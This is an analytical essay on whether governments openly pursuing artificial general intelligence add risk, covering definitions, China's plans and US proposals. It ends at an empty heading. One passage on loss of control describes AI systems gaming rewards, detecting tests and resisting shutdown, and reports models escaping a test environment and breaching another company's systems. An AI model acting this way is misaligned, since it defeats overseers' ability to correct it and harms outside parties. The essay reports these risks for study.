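# Do state research programmes that aim openly at artificial general intelligence carry different risks?

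## What it means for a state to aim at AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Many governments fund AI research, usually for particular uses such as medicine, industry or defence. Some have named AGI itself as a goal, or have advisers who urge them to. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that such a race could end in defeat by a rival, in war, or in machines that nobody controls.

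The difference in risk between a government that aims at AGI and one that pays only for better cancer screening is less clear than it seems, partly because the terms are imprecise and partly because private firms pursue AGI whatever governments announce.

### AGI, narrow AI and general-purpose AI

Narrow AI is built for one task or field. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. General-purpose AI can be used for many tasks, whether or not its maker is aiming at AGI. GPT-5, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, handles text, images and audio, and can summarise a contract or write computer code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform, without requiring it to match people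 at any of them.

No system is generally agreed to be AGI. The nearest candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether this model qualifies. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang, who runs the chip maker, declared days later that the model qualifies. It also quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who calls the models "astounding" but says they are plainly not AGI.

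Who is right depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they score on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with both getting zero for storing new long-term memories. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, require AGI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans. Other definitions are commercial. Huang said in March 2026 that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that set the threshold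 at $100 billion in profits.

More evidence about what the systems can do may not settle what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites the dispute over a 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted. The choice of definition also moves forecasts by decades. In one expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. A government that announces AGI as its goal therefore reveals little about its aim until it defines the term. In China's case, readers also dispute how to translate the term.

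The line between narrow and general AI is no clearer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, is the usual hard case. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. Its table, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), puts AlphaFold under "Superhuman Narrow AI", and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also classifies it as narrow. Bengio and colleagues list a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein. The newer version may explain some of the difference, but the rest seems to depend on whether one counts the fields a model covers, which is one here, or the tasks it can do, which are many.

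Two categories, narrow and general, may be too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposal to use five levels of generality instead. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality is also separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that even human intelligence is truly general. If that is right, a machine that matched people would not be general either. State programmes therefore fall along a range, and "narrow programme" and "AGI programme" are labels for its two ends.

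### What a government declares, funds, gets and uses

Arguments about state AGI programmes often fail to distinguish four things that do not always occur together: a government's declared aim, the work it funds, the capability that work produces, and the use of that capability.

The aims that states declare for AI are mostly about prosperity. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found twelve kinds of objective in national AI strategies, with economic competitiveness and scientific leadership at the centre; 45% of the strategies named national security. A state can support AGI development well beyond what it declares, without running an AGI project itself. The AI Now Institute describes the US government under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the "chief enabler" of American firms in their race to AGI, through investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction.

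Research can also produce more general systems than its developers aimed for. Developers trained language models on one task, predicting the next word in a text, and got systems that could do many things nobody had trained them for. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that this task was special because mastering it takes so much knowledge of the world. A system's generality doesn't determine how people use it, either. A company can use a very general model to answer customer complaints, and a specialist tool for drug discovery can help someone find a poison.

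The table sets declared aim against resulting capability.

| Declared aim | General capability results | Narrow capability results |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Plausible case: a government carries out the 2024 US proposal and trains a model that works across most fields | The US Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which sought broad advances in AI before the term AGI existed and, according to the AI Now Institute, failed even on its own terms |
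| Applications | Plausible case: a health ministry orders a scan reader, and the contractor retrains a general-purpose model on X-rays | Plausible case: a health ministry orders a scan reader, and the contractor builds a model that can only read scans |

The two health ministries have the same aim and could announce it in the same words. Bengio and colleagues give retraining on radiological images as an ordinary example of how developers adapt a general model, and they estimate that developing a leading general system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an existing one is far cheaper, so programmes with modest aims will probably often use a general system, which may keep its wider abilities after retraining.

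### Five routes from aim to risk

A state's declared aim of building AGI could change the risk of catastrophe by affecting how dangerous the system is, what signal rivals receive, how much money, centralisation and secrecy follow, how much attention safety gets, and who ends up holding power.

A system's hazard depends on what it can do, regardless of what its sponsor calls it. Aiming at AGI therefore adds risk of this kind only to the extent that it makes a general system more likely or brings one sooner. Failure or malicious use of a general system can do harm in more places, especially if the system is also autonomous. If the programme fails to produce such a system, as Strategic Computing did, the aim adds no risk of this kind.

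A state AGI project could provoke rivals even if it never built anything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a US national project would alarm other countries, and says it could push China into an arms race or into threats of sabotage. The effect of declaring the aim openly depends on what rivals already believe. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If they are right, an American declaration could still change Chinese leaders' minds. A government that already takes OpenAI's announcements as proof of a race would learn less from it.

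A goal as large as AGI also attracts large budgets and encourages a government to centralise the work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that such a project could use so much computing power that it would in effect ban the largest training runs elsewhere. At least within the country, that might ease race dynamics, the pressure on developers to hurry and spend less on safety for fear that a rival will finish first. Centralisation would also create a single point of failure, and secrecy would protect the work from theft but also shield it from outside criticism.

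The hardest effect to judge is whether aiming openly at AGI makes safety better or worse. A race gives each side a reason to skimp on safety, but people who say openly that they are building AGI have to consider what happens if they succeed. Google DeepMind, which pursues AGI, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). A team that thinks it is building a tool to read scans has no obvious reason to write such a plan, even when the tool runs on a general-purpose model. An explicit aim could therefore increase attention to safety, provided the people in charge have the time and authority to act on what they find.

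The AI Now Institute fears that AGI would further concentrate power in the few companies that control data and computing. A state project would put that power in a government's hands. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes one possible goal for such a project as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A state with that lead might use it to restrain dangerous AI elsewhere, or to impose its own values on everyone. Citizens can vote some governments out, unlike companies, but governments also command armies and police.

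### Loss of control, misuse and conflict

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could begin with a failure of alignment, the work of making a system act as its designers or users intend. Developers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so tests may not reveal which goal a system has, and models are increasingly able to detect tests. Rendall and colleagues add that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, which would give a misaligned system a reason to resist shutdown. They concede that none of this is inevitable. A small-scale warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and breached the systems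 of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Misuse needs no such failure, because an obedient system will also carry out harmful orders. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a Washington meeting, reports that several speakers warned that AI could let non-experts do weapons work that has traditionally taken extensive technical training. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In a state programme, the state itself could also misuse the system, against its neighbours or its own population.

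Conflict between states could break out before anyone has AGI. AI capability is harder for inspectors to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and both may expect to win. A state might strike first if it feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues take this risk seriously but also give reasons to doubt it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the most likely opponents, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligent AI.

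### What a state adds to private work

Firms already have the aim and the money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts that in January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI whose objectives included AGI. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a single site in Texas. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought private incentives were driving the gains from advanced AI more than any coordinated state strategy was.

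The risk that a state programme adds is the difference in risk between a world with the programme, in which firms adjust to it, and a world with the firms alone. This is smaller than the whole risk of AGI and could be negative. Suppose firms would reach AGI in 2030 and a state programme brings that forward to 2029. The world then loses a year of preparation, and the programme may also change safety, rivalry and control for better or worse. To isolate the effect of the declared aim, one must also hold the budget fixed and ask what would have happened if the same government had spent the same sum on applications.

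The risks depend heavily on how the state deals with AI firms. It can join the race as another competitor, pay the firms to go faster, or take over their work. A takeover may end the domestic race and intensify the foreign one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the status quo does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* allows that a national project could instead decide its course is too dangerous and switch to building the technology to enforce a halt. If Brockman is right that AGI has already arrived, a state can no longer hasten its arrival, and aiming at AGI would matter mainly through its effects on rivals, secrecy, safety and power.

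### What the evidence can show

No government has carried an AGI programme through to the end, so nobody can compare the outcomes directly. Official documents show what a government chose to declare, and sometimes what it budgeted, but they are poor evidence of what happens in the laboratory. Counts of AGI projects show how many groups state the goal and whether they publish anything on safety, but they miss secret work, and a project that publishes nothing on safety may still be working on it. Formal models show what follows if rivals have certain payoffs and information, but not whether Washington and Beijing have those payoffs. Experiments put people under something like the pressure of a race, but the stakes are small and the participants are not usually government ministers.

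Past state programmes had real budgets and rivals, but they were few, and none was building a machine that might pursue its own goals. AI systems already in use provide the most direct evidence on hazard, but that evidence comes mostly from private systems weaker than the ones people fear. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or get proof too late if they wait for it.

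Expert judgement is the only direct evidence about systems nobody has built, and it is inconsistent. Sarma and colleagues found that changing how a survey frames the same definition can shift the estimated date by ten to fifteen years. They also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

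## What China's plans say about AGI

Americans who call for a crash programme to build AGI usually name China as the rival to beat, so much of their case depends on whether the Chinese government is trying to build it. Most of the evidence is in public plans issued by the State Council (China's cabinet), the National People's Congress (its legislature), and provincial and city governments. Several of these plans use the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). Chinese speakers use it for AGI in the American sense, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which already exists.

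### One line in 2017, then local programmes

The State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, the year after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion of the board game Go. According to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project now based at Stanford University, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The opening paragraph mentions a "first-mover advantage" in AI as a whole rather than AGI in particular, and the uses listed for AI include factories, medicine, cities, farms and defence. The plan also calls for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The dangers it lists include lost privacy and changes in employment, but not machines that escape human control.

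AGI appears in the 2017 plan as a research topic, in a phrase about "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of 通用人工智能 (AGI). Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, published in the newsletter *High Capacity*, calls this a single passing mention. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a brief for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, sees it as the start of a national aim. But Johnson is inconsistent, quoting the term from the 2017 plan and later stating that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" it. Chan's reading seems right for 2017, because a line about mathematical theory doesn't commit anyone to building AGI.

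Local governments went further. In 2020 the Beijing city government backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 it issued measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Johnson calls these measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. The measures also cover shared computing power, open training data, platforms for evaluating AGI, and uses in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Chan points out that any Chinese city would take these steps to support AI, and that the measures use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably.

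Other places used the label even more loosely. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" that drew over 120 enterprises. Days later Anhui province co-hosted a similar contest for more than 300 teams, as part of a three-year plan for "general AI", and offered subsidies to winners who set up locally. These were contests for business applications, so officials probably weren't looking for a machine that could match people at most cognitive tasks. Shanghai's notice of April 2025 looks more like a research agenda. It divides the field into embodied intelligence (AI with a physical body, such as a robot) and scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

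CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes initiatives in Wuhan that aim to advance towards general AI by exposing AI to real-world problems. On this view, a robot in a factory is also an experiment in general intelligence, so a programme that seems only to apply AI can still have AGI as its long-term aim. This makes it harder to distinguish seeking AGI from spreading useful AI.

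### The adoption targets of 2025

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" action plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation (Hope, 2025, *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*). It aims for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for AI to be integrated throughout the economy by 2035 (Kong and Li, 2026, *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*).

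These figures are less exact than they look. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the German research institute MERICS, Arcesati regards them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Still, they are targets for the use of AI, and there are no comparable targets for AGI. Chan notes that the action plan doesn't refer to AGI directly.

Johnson nonetheless presents the action plan as proof that AGI had reached national planning, because it promotes agents and large models, which Johnson calls "applied AGI". Johnson also concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy when the industry ministry told officials in June 2025 to coordinate 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) with models for particular industries. That conclusion follows only if every general-purpose model counts as AGI, a definition so broad that it would treat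 a government's purchase of a chatbot licence as pursuit of AGI.

Translation makes some of Johnson's evidence sound stronger than it is. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, that China should 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. Johnson first renders this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese phrase contains no word for "decisive", and Johnson elsewhere translates it as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". An American reader who worries about a decisive strategic advantage would take the first version much more seriously. According to Chan, Xi didn't mention AGI at that meeting.

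### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, came before the legislature in March 2026. The final text, printed in the gazette of the National People's Congress (2026), includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for AGI", though translating the term as "AGI" is disputed. The phrase is 12 characters long in a text of about 80,000. It appears on page 329, in Part 4, Chapter 12, Section 2, at the end of a sentence that encourages work on AI that handles several kinds of data, agents, embodied intelligence and swarms. The plan attaches no deadline, budget or responsible agency to it.

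A box on frontier science also includes a less noticed goal, 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore", but the phrase comes last in an item on brain science that is mostly about brain health and disease. The same box has a separate item on AI, which covers chips, software, model architectures, algorithms and safety technology but does not mention 通用人工智能, "artificial general intelligence".

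A comparison with other goals in the plan shows how little it commits the government to on AGI.

| Goal | What the plan calls for | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | "Explore" development paths | None |
| Brain-inspired general intelligence | "Build" a system | None |
| AI adoption | "Fully implement" AI+ | A chapter, and a box with six areas |
| Chips, machine tools, basic software and other core technologies | "Decisive breakthroughs" | Use of "extraordinary measures" |
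| Nuclear fusion | Breakthroughs in key technologies | Experiments with burning plasma |
| Advanced 5G networks | Build base stations | 500,000 stations |

Chinese planners have specific language for crash programmes, and they used it for chips. They use "explore" (探索) for things they are willing to try, including prize-based research funding and spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren.

AI as a whole did become far more prominent. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Another contributor, Johanna Costigan, notes that the government's 2026 work report didn't mention AGI, and infers that officials see it as a long-term matter that belongs in a five-year plan but not in a one-year plan.

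Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This is true only if the 2017 line doesn't count. The new phrase does seem more significant, since it concerns developing AGI itself and not only its mathematical theory. It also suggests that the term has moved up from local to national policy. Hope describes the same path for AI+, which local governments tried out for years before central planners adopted it.

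The plan's safety provisions cover AI in general, and none deals specifically with a system that matches or exceeds human abilities. They call for risk management throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for better algorithm registration and safety assessment. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the draft called for further refinement of AI regulation without giving details. The plan doesn't yet show that aiming openly at AGI makes a government think harder about what would happen if it succeeded.

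### Two meanings of one term

通用 means "general" or "for common use", and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". Costigan translates the full term as "general-purpose" AI, where "general" refers to the range of things people can use the tool for. American definitions of AGI usually emphasise human-like intelligence instead. But Paul Triolo, in the same DigiChina forum, translates the plan's term as "artificial general intelligence". So does Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). EUCLERA's English translation of the plan, hosted by the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber, uses "general AI", which could mean either.

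Xinhua's choice is good evidence that the American reading isn't just a foreign mistake, but it isn't conclusive. Its translator may have used the standard English equivalent without considering what the planners meant.

The surrounding text supports both sides. The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific large models (行业专用大模型) to develop together. There 通用 clearly means "general-purpose", which helps Costigan's case. But if 通用人工智能 also meant only general-purpose AI, the planners would be asking researchers to look for a path to something that already exists, since the next sentence asks companies to put it to use. The phrase therefore probably refers to something beyond today's models, even if that falls short of what OpenAI or Google DeepMind means by AGI.

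Chan's main evidence for the weaker reading comes from 2023, when the official report of a Politburo meeting used the term and the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, later explained it. The newspaper contrasted AI that performs specific tasks with general AI that can combine text, images and speech and apply what it knows to new problems. Many current models would meet that description. Chan treats the article as support for "general-purpose", but it also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as reasoning in a human-like way, which is close to the American idea.

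Other official usage is just as loose. CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, used 通用人工智能 in the title of an industry survey but gave the market size for large language models. Company leaders are often clearer. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said his firm's destination was AGI, using the English abbreviation. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and predicted that AI would go on to surpass people and improve itself.

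The Chinese government probably has no single meaning for "AGI", and officials may find the ambiguity useful. A city can call its chatbot subsidies an AGI programme, and a researcher who wants to build a humanlike mind can apply for money under the same heading.

### Whether AGI is central to the strategy

Johnson's best argument, which doesn't depend on translation, is that adoption and frontier research support each other. Useful products bring in money and political support, while frontier research gives China technology that no foreign government can cut off. A government could therefore talk mostly about factories and hospitals and still want AGI. Johnson adds that the state coordinates companies, laboratories and computing centres under what it calls a "new national system", and that this makes firms such as Alibaba, which openly seek AGI, part of a national effort.

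This shows that adoption targets don't rule out an AGI aim, but not that the government has one. Johnson was writing in October 2025, five months before the Five-Year Plan. If AGI had already been central to the strategy, the plan would have been the obvious place to show it, but the plan mentions AGI in only one clause, while it calls for extraordinary measures on chips. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes a looser relationship between state and industry than Johnson does. He says the state doesn't direct firms to build particular models, but uses subsidies and procurement to make its priorities profitable, and firms then pursue them.

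The view that Chinese policy is mainly about adopting AI explains the documents better. Arcesati finds two main themes, spreading AI through industry and science and reducing dependence on foreign chips, and contrasts them with the billions spent on pursuing superintelligence in the United States. Chan offers three reasons why Chinese officials might care less about AGI than American officials do. They are unsure that today's methods will lead to it. They doubt that the first to reach it will win everything, since Chinese firms have often caught up quickly. They also see AI as a general technology like electricity or the internet, which had no winner.

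Those reasons are plausible, but Chan supports the second by quoting technologists at a conference, and they may not speak for the government. Chan also proposes three things to watch, all of which outsiders can check.

A government trying to build AGI as soon as possible would presumably import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, but China has restricted imports to protect its own chip makers. This is evidence against a rush to AGI. It is weaker evidence against a longer effort, because a government that expected AGI in 15 years might well accept slower progress now to secure its own supply of chips. Arcesati adds that the restrictions seem to allow foreign chips for more advanced tasks.

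Chan also sees no sign that the state is centralising computing power by taking over data centres from companies like Alibaba and Tencent. The government does want a national computing network, which Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, interprets as an attempt to get more out of hardware the country already has. The Five-Year Plan so far calls only for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" clusters, but these could matter more than the network, since training the largest models takes a great many chips in one place.

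Openness is the indicator that has changed most since Chan wrote in February 2026. Chinese laboratories were then releasing their most powerful models for anyone to download, which would make little sense if they were trying to protect a lead in a race. By the World AI Conference that summer, it was less certain that this openness would last. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, and Xi again praised open source. But press reports indicated that the government was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. Such restrictions would weaken Chan's case but not prove the opposite, since a government might also want them for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse.

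Local officials' actions after March 2026 also fit the adoption view. The headline targets in Chongqing Municipal Government's five-year AI plan, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued in July, are adoption above 90% for new devices and agents and a core industry worth more than 250 billion yuan, both by 2030. Neither is an AGI goal, even though Chongqing has a state institute for general AI.

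### Institutes and money

Some state-backed institutes have AGI as their stated goal. The clearest case is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher, founded it in 2020 after returning from the University of California, Los Angeles. Johnson describes its task as building "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people. That is close to the American sense of AGI, so the translation dispute doesn't affect this case. BIGAI's partners include Peking and Tsinghua universities, and the ministries of science and education back it.

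The institute's brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general AI", World Robot Conference, 2026), records its growing place in the state system. In 2021 Zhu set up special AGI classes at the two universities, and in 2023 the institute and Peking University founded a national key laboratory for general AI. In 2024 BIGAI unveiled Tong Tong, a virtual little girl whom the brochure calls the world's first general intelligent agent, and the Beijing government included her in its annual work report. If a 2024 system qualifies, the institute must be using a lower standard for general intelligence than most American forecasters do.

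Johnson names BIGAI's backers, but neither Johnson nor Chan says how much funding it receives, so it is hard to tell whether the institute is a national priority or mainly one professor's laboratory. The same is true of the other state bodies with general AI in their names, which include a software centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a new institute at the University of Science and Technology of China. Neither Johnson nor Chan describes safety research at any of these bodies, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because both were writing about strategy and had little reason to look for it.

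Most of the publicly known funding goes to things any kind of AI needs. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional subsidies for chip companies. According to Sun, energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by as much as half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. The same chip can help train a scan reader or an attempt at AGI, so these figures are weak evidence of what the government is aiming for. They do show that it has put far more publicly known funding into self-reliance than into any institute with AGI in its name.

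Some of this support still reaches people who want to build AGI. The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and the chief executives of Zhipu and Alibaba have all stated that ambition, and cheaper power and better Chinese chips help them whatever the official priority is. Local governments have also set up laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Lab, which High Capacity describes as important for basic research and for training researchers. China may therefore bring AGI closer without a national AGI programme, much as the AI Now Institute thinks the United States has done by supporting its own firms.

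### What documents can show about intent

Published plans are good evidence of what a government wants its officials and companies to hear, especially in China, where local governments and firms adjust their behaviour to them. They are weaker evidence of what leaders privately believe, and they can't rule out a secret programme. Chan replies that a government with something to hide would stop its company bosses from talking about AGI so often, but such talk could just as well serve as cover. The shortage of computing power is a better reason to doubt that a secret programme exists. *High Capacity* reports that China still lags far behind the United States in computing power, so a secret project on the largest scale would have to take scarce chips away from companies that would notice the loss.

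The documents show that the Chinese state is interested in AGI, pays for some research openly aimed at it and has now put something like it in a national plan. They don't show that it is racing to build AGI first. That conclusion could change quickly if a later document attached a budget, a deadline or a responsible ministry to the twelve characters.

The United States could be unprepared for a sudden Chinese lead if American leaders don't notice that China is racing to build AGI, and it may hurry for no reason if they wrongly believe that China is. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, notes that the American story of a race assumes China is racing too. Chan suspects that officials in Washington project their own attitudes onto Beijing.

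The second mistake can be self-fulfilling, since an American programme might provoke the Chinese one it was meant to beat. Chinese leaders already watch what other governments declare. The 2017 plan partly based its case on the strategies of "major developed countries", which it described as trying to seize the initiative in AI. CCID's 2025 survey listed Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project by OpenAI and other companies, among measures by governments and international bodies. A Chinese official who relied on that list could easily mistake a private investment for a state programme.

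## What the United States and other governments have declared and funded

Neither the United States nor China has a crash programme to build AGI, though Americans who want one point to China. In November 2024 an official commission asked Congress to create one. Since then the government has pursued deregulation, AI for science and wider military use of AI. It has also told the Pentagon to study AGI and set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which so far works mostly on overseeing private companies.

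### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program", comparable to the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is the first of ten recommendations, out of 32, that the commission marked as especially important. All 12 members approved the report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, and the commission can recommend laws but can't make them.

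The commissioners wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that directs industrial supplies to national defence. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a chip maker might have had to serve the AGI project before a hospital or an AI company outside the project.

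Neither request involves a government laboratory, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The companies already trying to build AGI would have continued their work with public money and priority access to scarce parts. Most of the added risk would therefore have come from existing developers moving faster, and from rivals reading the word "racing" in an official American policy. The commissioners named no budget, and their recommendation has no safety provisions.

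Their definition of AGI is also inconsistent. It requires systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine could meet the first standard without meeting the second. Under the first, the programme could stop at about the level that Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks GPT-6 Astra has already reached. The second is closer to superintelligence, which would be much harder to control. Congress would have had to choose between the two standards before anyone could tell whether the programme had succeeded.

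### The evidence that China was racing

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will tip the balance of power. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made a similar argument to Reuters and added that China was "racing towards AGI".

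The chapter doesn't support that claim. It describes heavy Chinese investment in AI for economic growth and for military uses such as uncrewed vehicles and decision-making, with "mixed success". The United States led in AI models and total computing power, and it and like-minded countries led in advanced chips. The commissioners also listed past achievements of Chinese state programmes, from the atomic bomb in 1964 to Tianhe-1A, once the world's fastest computer. These achievements show that China can organise a national technical effort, but they don't show that it had organised one for AGI.

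The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection on the day the report came out, in the Obsolete article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely counted only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Lovely also found technical errors, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a model. These errors make it harder to trust the commissioners' judgement on a goal as technical as AGI, though they have no bearing on what China intends.

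Lovely's own evidence about China is weaker. China's 2017 plan set a 2030 target for its AI industry, which Lovely converts to about $190 billion. A market forecast put the industry at $155 billion by 2030 anyway, so the target looks like ordinary industrial ambition. A government expecting AGI would presumably have expected much faster growth. But the plan was seven years old by 2024 and predated ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted by then.

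The commissioners may also have known more than they published. They received classified briefings, and their rules allow them to put sensitive findings in a classified annex. Still, Helberg made the claim in public, and hadn't answered Lovely's request for comment when the article appeared. People outside the government can't check any classified evidence for the claim, and the Chinese plans published since then don't supply the missing evidence.

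In March 2026 the research working group of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission stressed a different danger in *Two Loops* (2026). The paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on the risk that freely available Chinese models will spread through China's factories and generate industrial data that other countries lack. According to the paper, even successful controls on computing power for training might not prevent this. An American AGI programme wouldn't obviously prevent it either, unless AGI made that data much less valuable.

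### Whether winning would help

Other critics thought the programme would be a mistake even if China were racing. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, called an AGI race a "suicide race". He argued that a machine better than people at AI research could keep improving itself, and that nobody knows how to control it. This objection depends on alignment remaining unsolved, and it applies to private companies as well as states. A state programme would increase the risk if it left less time to solve alignment.

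In a comment reprinted by Obsolete, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a government gains little by getting AGI first if it is unwilling to take drastic action. Gwern imagines that the United States gets AGI a year before China. Chinese leaders, now knowing that AGI is possible, start a crash programme and copy or steal much of the method. The United States could use its year to take drastic action, such as sabotaging Chinese projects or threatening war. It could also sell China access to its system, or enjoy faster economic growth until the lead runs out.

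Helberg's historical argument about first movers doesn't answer this, because it depends on the lead lasting. A supporter of the programme could reply that the lead might grow, since AGI could speed up American research. But then the plan relies on rapid self-improvement, which is what Tegmark fears most.

Gwern also passed on an account from Steve Hsu, a commentator who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science and technology. After meeting Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024, Hsu reported that there was no race on the Chinese side. He said people there expected to catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough and then make more money from it. The account is more credible because it goes against Hsu's usual emphasis on Chinese strength, but it is one visitor's impression, retold by someone else.

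### AI for science

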